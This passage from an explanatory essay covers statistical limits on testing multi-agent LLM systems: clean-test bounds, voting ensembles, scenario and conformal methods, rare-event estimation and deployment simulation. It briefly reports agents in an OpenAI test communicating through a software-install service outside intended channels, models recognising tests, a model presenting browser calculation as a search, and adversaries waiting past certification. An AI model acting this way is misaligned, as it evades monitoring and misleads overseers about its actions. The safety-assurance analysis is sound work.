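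Engineers can verify rules about who may send which message, and when, in the same way. *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (2026) translates message protocols with probabilistic choices into a form that PRISM, a widely used model checker, can analyse. *Semantic Fusion* (2026) treats an LLM as a source of proposed updates drawn from a probability distribution. It proves that, under its rules for sharing information, what an agent does in its own part of the shared memory matches what happens there in the whole system, so engineers can verify many properties one part at a time. But computing a probability of harm this way would require knowing the LLM's distribution of proposals, which engineers can only estimate from samples.

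All these proofs depend on the software enforcing the rules. In OpenAI's July 2026 test, agents communicated through a service for installing software, which a proof covering only the intended channels would not have ruled out. If enforcement fails with probability ε, the proved limit on the chance of harm rises by up to ε. When all agents use the same gateway, one failure can affect all of them, and adding more agents does not make that failure less likely.

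## What testing can establish

An engineer can prove that a gateway blocks unapproved deletions, but has to run an LLM agent and count its harmful attempts to learn how often it makes them. Even a count of zero gives only an upper limit on the rate of harmful attempts, and that limit depends on the number of tests.

### The rule of three

An agent that fails with probability p gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. After a clean result, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that brings this probability down to 5%:

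(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were above this limit, the agent would fail at least one test more than 95% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact limit for small medical trials. For example, if seven patients take a treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%.

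*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. Showing that a harm rate is below 1% takes 299 clean tests, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Nazeri and colleagues' formula gave 5,300 for the 0.1% limit because it used 99% confidence and also allowed for a lower bound on the rate.

A system that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without a failure. A tester who allows one failure needs 473 tests to establish the same limit, and this system then passes 32% of the time.

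### Testing single agents or the whole system

Suppose the company wants to show that the chance that at least one of its thousand agents acts harmfully is at most 1% per task. By the union bound, it is enough to show that p ≤ 0.00001 for each agent, which takes about 300,000 clean single-agent tests. The company can also run all thousand agents together and count each run as one test. It then needs 299 clean runs, or 299,000 agent-runs, so the two methods require almost the same amount of testing.

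Single-agent tests don't require any assumption about how the agents' failures are related, and the agents need not be identical. If the tester picks an agent at random for each test, the results put an upper limit on the average p. The union bound uses the sum of p over all the agents, which is a thousand times that average. But the method assumes that an agent behaves the same among other agents as it does alone, and that the system fails only if some agent does. It would miss a false claim that spreads between agents, or a database that overloads when every agent uses its full allowance.

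Whole-system runs include these interactions if the test has the same agents, links, tools and shared files as the deployment, and each run lasts long enough for errors to spread. The tester also has to recognize when the group has failed, which can be hard when each seller merely matches a competitor's price. And the runs must be independent, unlike those in OpenAI's July 2026 test, where the agents found a way to communicate.

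Whole-system runs and single-agent tests can give opposite results. If each agent's chance of failing a task, p, is 0.001 and all thousand agents always fail on the same tasks, the chance of any failure is 0.1%, well within the requirement. The system would pass all 299 whole-system runs 74% of the time, but 300,000 single-agent tests would produce about 300 failures. If the agents failed independently, the chance of any failure would be 63%, and three whole-system runs would reveal at least one failure 95% of the time.

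These limits apply to one task per agent. By the union bound, a failure probability below 1 in 36,500 per day keeps the chance of any failure over a year of daily tasks below 1%. Showing that a system meets this daily limit takes about 109,000 whole-system runs without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives limits for agents attempting multi-step tasks, warns that such certificates depend on assumptions that the audits do not test.

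### A vote among three models

Tunctürk and colleagues tried to combine single-agent tests with a description of how the group can fail. In their experiment with chemical hazard statements, they first estimated a range of failure probabilities for each model. They calculated each estimate from the test results and a starting assumption, and varied that assumption to get the range. The range does not include sampling error, so it is not a confidence interval.

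They then put these ranges into a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the probability of each event depends on others. In this network, the vote fails if at least two of the three agents fail, and the system fails if either the vote or the program that counts it fails. If m is the chance of a wrong majority and v is the chance that the counting program fails, the system fails with probability

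v + (1 − v)m.

This can never be lower than v, even with a thousand perfect agents. The table shows the results for the assumed mix of substances. The predicted range for the vote uses v = 0.001.

| System | Failed runs | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
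| Majority vote, predicted | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, measured | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

By these estimates, the vote beat the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. If v were 5%, the vote's predicted range would be 8.3% to 10.8%, and it would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

Shared causes of failure made little difference to the prediction. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that some fraction of the best model's failures affected all three models. Raising that fraction from 0% to 100% moved the upper end of the predicted range only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because the best model rarely fails. Their assumption leaves out causes that mislead only the two weaker models, even though two wrong models are enough to produce a wrong majority.

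The vote corrected 36 of the 37 errors that single models made. It missed one because of a rule for incomplete votes. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree on each hazard statement, and one of them left a statement out. The network did not include this rule. Engineers therefore need to test how the counting program handles missing answers as well as complete ones.

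### How many tests the runs are worth

Three of the 270 runs failed for technical reasons, leaving 267. Because the runs repeated the same nine substances, Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that they amount to between 9 and 267 independent tests. The weakest model failed on three substances, all ten times on each, so its nine repeat runs on each substance added nothing to the first. All seven of Gemini's failures were on a single substance. Both models ran at temperature zero, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer.

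The formula for the effective number of voters applies here too. If the outcomes of any two runs on the same substance have correlation r, ten runs on each of nine substances are worth

90/(1 + 9r)

independent tests. For the best model, the rule for clean tests then gives a 95% upper limit of 3.3% if r = 0, about 17% if r = 0.5 and 28% if r = 1. Even the last figure assumes that the nine substances were a random sample, but the researchers chose them ad hoc.

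The clustering also makes it hard to check whether the models err independently. If the two weaker models' failures were independent, they would have failed together about three times, but they never did. However, of the seven substances with several hazard statements, one model failed on one and the other failed on three. By chance alone, there would be no overlap between their failures four times out of seven. A company with a fixed testing budget would usually learn more from new tasks than from repeating old ones.

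### Plans fitted to sampled scenarios

The rule of three applies to systems whose design was fixed before testing. If engineers choose a design because it works on their data, its success on those data is weaker evidence. They can use the scenario approach to calculate how much more data they need.

Suppose an operator must plan when each of N electric cars will charge over the next 24 hours, without knowing the electricity prices. The operator collects prices from M past days, finds the plan whose highest cost over those days is lowest, and treats that cost as the upper limit for new days. A new day on which the plan costs more than this is a violation. Only some of the past days determine the plan, since removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. A plan that contains more numbers can depend on more of the days, so it needs more data.

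A plan for a thousand cars contains 24,000 numbers. Pantazis, Fele and Margellos (2020), in *On the probabilistic feasibility of solutions in multi-agent optimization problems under uncertainty*, proved that only the 24 numbers per car matter for a problem of this kind. If each agent chooses n numbers, the chance that the violation probability exceeds ε is at most

Σ C(M, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(M − j), for j from 0 to n.

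When n = 0, nothing is chosen and the formula becomes (1 − ε)^M, as for clean tests. The general scenario bound has the same form, with nN in place of n. The table gives how many past days are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of exceeding the ceiling is at most 1%.

| Number of cars | General scenario bound | Bound of Pantazis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,400 | about 3,400 |
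| 10 | about 27,000 | about 3,400 |
| 1,000 | about 2.4 million | about 3,400 |

The result does not depend on the number of cars because the uncertain part of the cost depends only on the fleet's total demand in each hour. A day's prices can therefore affect the plan only through the 24 hourly totals and the ceiling.

The theorem applies only if the costs are convex (roughly, they have no separate local minima), the best plan is unique, each car's limits are known, and the sampled days are independent. If the uncertainty affects each car's own charging limits, the paper's other main bound applies, and it can require more data as the number of cars grows. A violation here is only a cost overrun, so the result does not limit the chance that one of a thousand LLM agents deletes a database. If the plan changes electricity prices, past prices are no longer a fair sample. *Performative Scenario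 Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to decisions that change the data in this way.

### Error margins for many agents

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns past prediction errors into a safety margin. Suppose a warehouse robot predicts where another robot will be in one second and uses the largest of its last 19 errors as its margin. If the new case is like the earlier ones, each of the 20 errors, including the new one, is equally likely to be the largest, so the new error exceeds the margin with probability at most 5%.

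Given n past errors and a permitted risk δ, the robot sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This position exists only if n is at least 1/δ − 1. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely.

Covering many agents at once takes more data or joint runs. For a total risk of 5% across a thousand robots, the union bound allows each robot a risk of 0.005%, which requires 19,999 past errors. If the engineer instead runs all thousand robots together and records only the largest error in each run, 19 runs are enough. These runs contain 19,000 single predictions, so the amount of data is again nearly the same, but they also capture how the robots' errors are related.

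The margins also have to be wider. If errors are independent and normally distributed, a margin that covers all thousand robots is about twice as wide as one that covers a single robot. If large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the difference can be much greater. For example, if errors twice as large are a quarter as common, the margin has to be about 32 times as wide.

The 5% is also an average over the different sets of 19 joint runs the engineer could have drawn. After any one set, there is a 14% chance that the margin will fail on more than 10% of future runs. To be 95% confident that it will fail on at most 5% of them, the engineer needs 59 joint runs, the same as the number of tests without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 5%.

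Safety margins based on measured errors can become unreliable once the robots start using them. Robots that keep a wider distance move differently, which changes how their neighbours move, so the errors may no longer resemble those measured earlier. The engineer then has to measure the errors again while the robots are using the margins.

### Very low failure rates

Some reliability requirements are too strict to verify by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, observing one failure would take an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing takes much less time when a system acts rarely and each test is quick. If a system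 handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 16 days.

Combining several moderately reliable programs lets designers avoid such tests only if the programs rarely fail together. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. Two programs that failed independently would then fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli show that if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it. Tests can therefore show that unreliable programs do not fail independently, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they cannot confirm that extremely reliable programs do.

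For the company, showing that one agent's failure rate p is no higher than 0.001 takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure. If the agents fail independently, a majority vote of three fails once in 334,000 tasks, and confirming that directly would take about a million votes without a failure. Extrapolating from smaller groups is risky. Even with complete data on pairs of models, the estimate of how often 67 models all failed together was too low.

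### Forecasting rare behaviour

Tests that end without a failure can still indicate how close the model came to one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that each test query produces harmful output, even if it produced none in the test. It then uses the ten highest chances to forecast the highest chance among many more queries.

The forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest chance by a constant factor. Suppose the highest chance is typically 1 in 10^6 among 100 queries and 1 in 10^4 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by another third, to about 2.7, gives a forecast of about 1 in 460 among 10,000 queries. Repeating the step gives about 1 in 60 among 100,000.

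Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the highest chance 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They did not test forecasts over more than a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. They also assumed that future queries would come from the same source as the test queries and attackers would not adapt to the model.

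Other researchers try to estimate one small probability directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9 as too small to estimate by ordinary sampling. A common solution is importance sampling, in which researchers draw answers from a model altered to give harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. A harmful answer that is 100,000 times as likely under the altered model counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model by changing its internal activity.

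Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead retrain the model to make the rare event more likely. For one type of event, with probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. They tested it on two small models, the larger with 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such estimates requires enormous samples. The estimate will usually be too low if the retrained model seldom produces some kinds of failure that the original can produce. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid a second model by repeatedly shifting sampling towards unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful.

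These methods apply to one model's outputs. In principle, a tester could treat a run of the whole group of agents as one output, but estimating the chance of harm would require repeating the run many times or finding an altered group that fails in the same ways.

### When conditions change

An estimate also depends on the tester's prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially between sets of prompts, and the researchers caution that these figures do not measure how common the behaviour is in real use.

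A test can go out of date even if the agents stay the same, because the mix of tasks can change. In the earlier example where agents fail only on the hardest 1% of tasks, p would rise from 0.001 to 0.005 if those tasks became 5% of the mix. In general, if no kind of task becomes more than five times as common, the failure rate can rise at most fivefold. To allow for a fivefold rise, a company needs about 1,500 whole-system runs without a failure instead of 299. These calculations don't cover kinds of tasks that were absent from the tests.

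Developers can make their tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company removes an old model's answer from a past conversation and has a new model write another. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and several models, the typical predicted rate was off by a factor of 1.5. The new models classified replayed and real conversations as tests at about the same rate, but they identified traditional tests almost every time. The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

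In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the results for GPT-5.4 were less favourable. Simulating deployment beat a simple forecast of no change for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, although it did better where rates changed substantially. Its worst error was for a model using its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors occurred because the software around the model was simulated imperfectly, and changes in users' prompts mattered less.

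Replaying recorded messages to test a new model is harder with a group of agents, because the new model may send its neighbours different messages, and their replies would then differ from the recorded ones. The tester has to run the whole group again to see these effects.

After a model update, the developer has to restart the count of clean tests unless they can show that the update doesn't affect the behaviour in question. Testing many versions also raises the chance that a faulty one passes by luck. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 299 tests, so if a developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Attackers may also wait until testing ends. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can exclude an adversary who changes nothing until after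 certification.

Repeating a test with a small group cannot reveal failures that occur only in larger groups. In the shared database example, a million clean runs with 50 agents would not show the overload that 100 can cause. Engineers can sometimes predict a critical size by testing at several smaller sizes. In the complete graph with aτ = 0.05, for example, the reproduction number rises from 0.45 with ten agents to 0.7 with fifteen, so an engineer who measured it could foresee trouble at about twenty. But a clean result puts an upper bound on the failure rate only at the size tested, unless a proof, such as one that establishes a cutoff, extends it to larger groups.
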